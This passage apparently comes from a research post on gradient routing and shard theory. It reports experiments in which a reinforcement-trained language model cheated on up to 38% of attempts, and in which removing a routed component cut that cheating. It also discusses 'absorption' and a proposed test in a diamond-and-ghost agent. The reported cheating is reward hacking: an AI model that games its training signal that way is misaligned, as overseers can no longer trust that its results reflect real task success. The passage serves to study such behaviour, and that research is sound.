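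With both sets in place, the model cheated in this way on up to 38% of its attempts. Removing the discard set cut all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. When the researchers trained the same design without routing, removing that set still left cheating at about 22%. This is good evidence that routing determined where the habit formed, and that reinforcement events can build a removable component in a language model. But the researchers had to force the events into that component, so we can't infer much from the result about where such habits form in ordinary training.

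Cloud and colleagues also suggest that routing some events affects where the network stores later ones, which they call absorption. Once the flagged events have built a useful feature in one place, similar unflagged events may strengthen that feature instead of building another elsewhere. This would fit shard theory well, because early reinforcement would determine which computation later reinforcement strengthens. Ward and colleagues describe their own evidence for absorption as weak, since the gradients in their small experiments did not divide strongly between the two sets. A tester could measure absorption directly in the diamond-and-ghost agent by withholding the labels from some ghost episodes and checking what share of their updates goes to the ghost expert.
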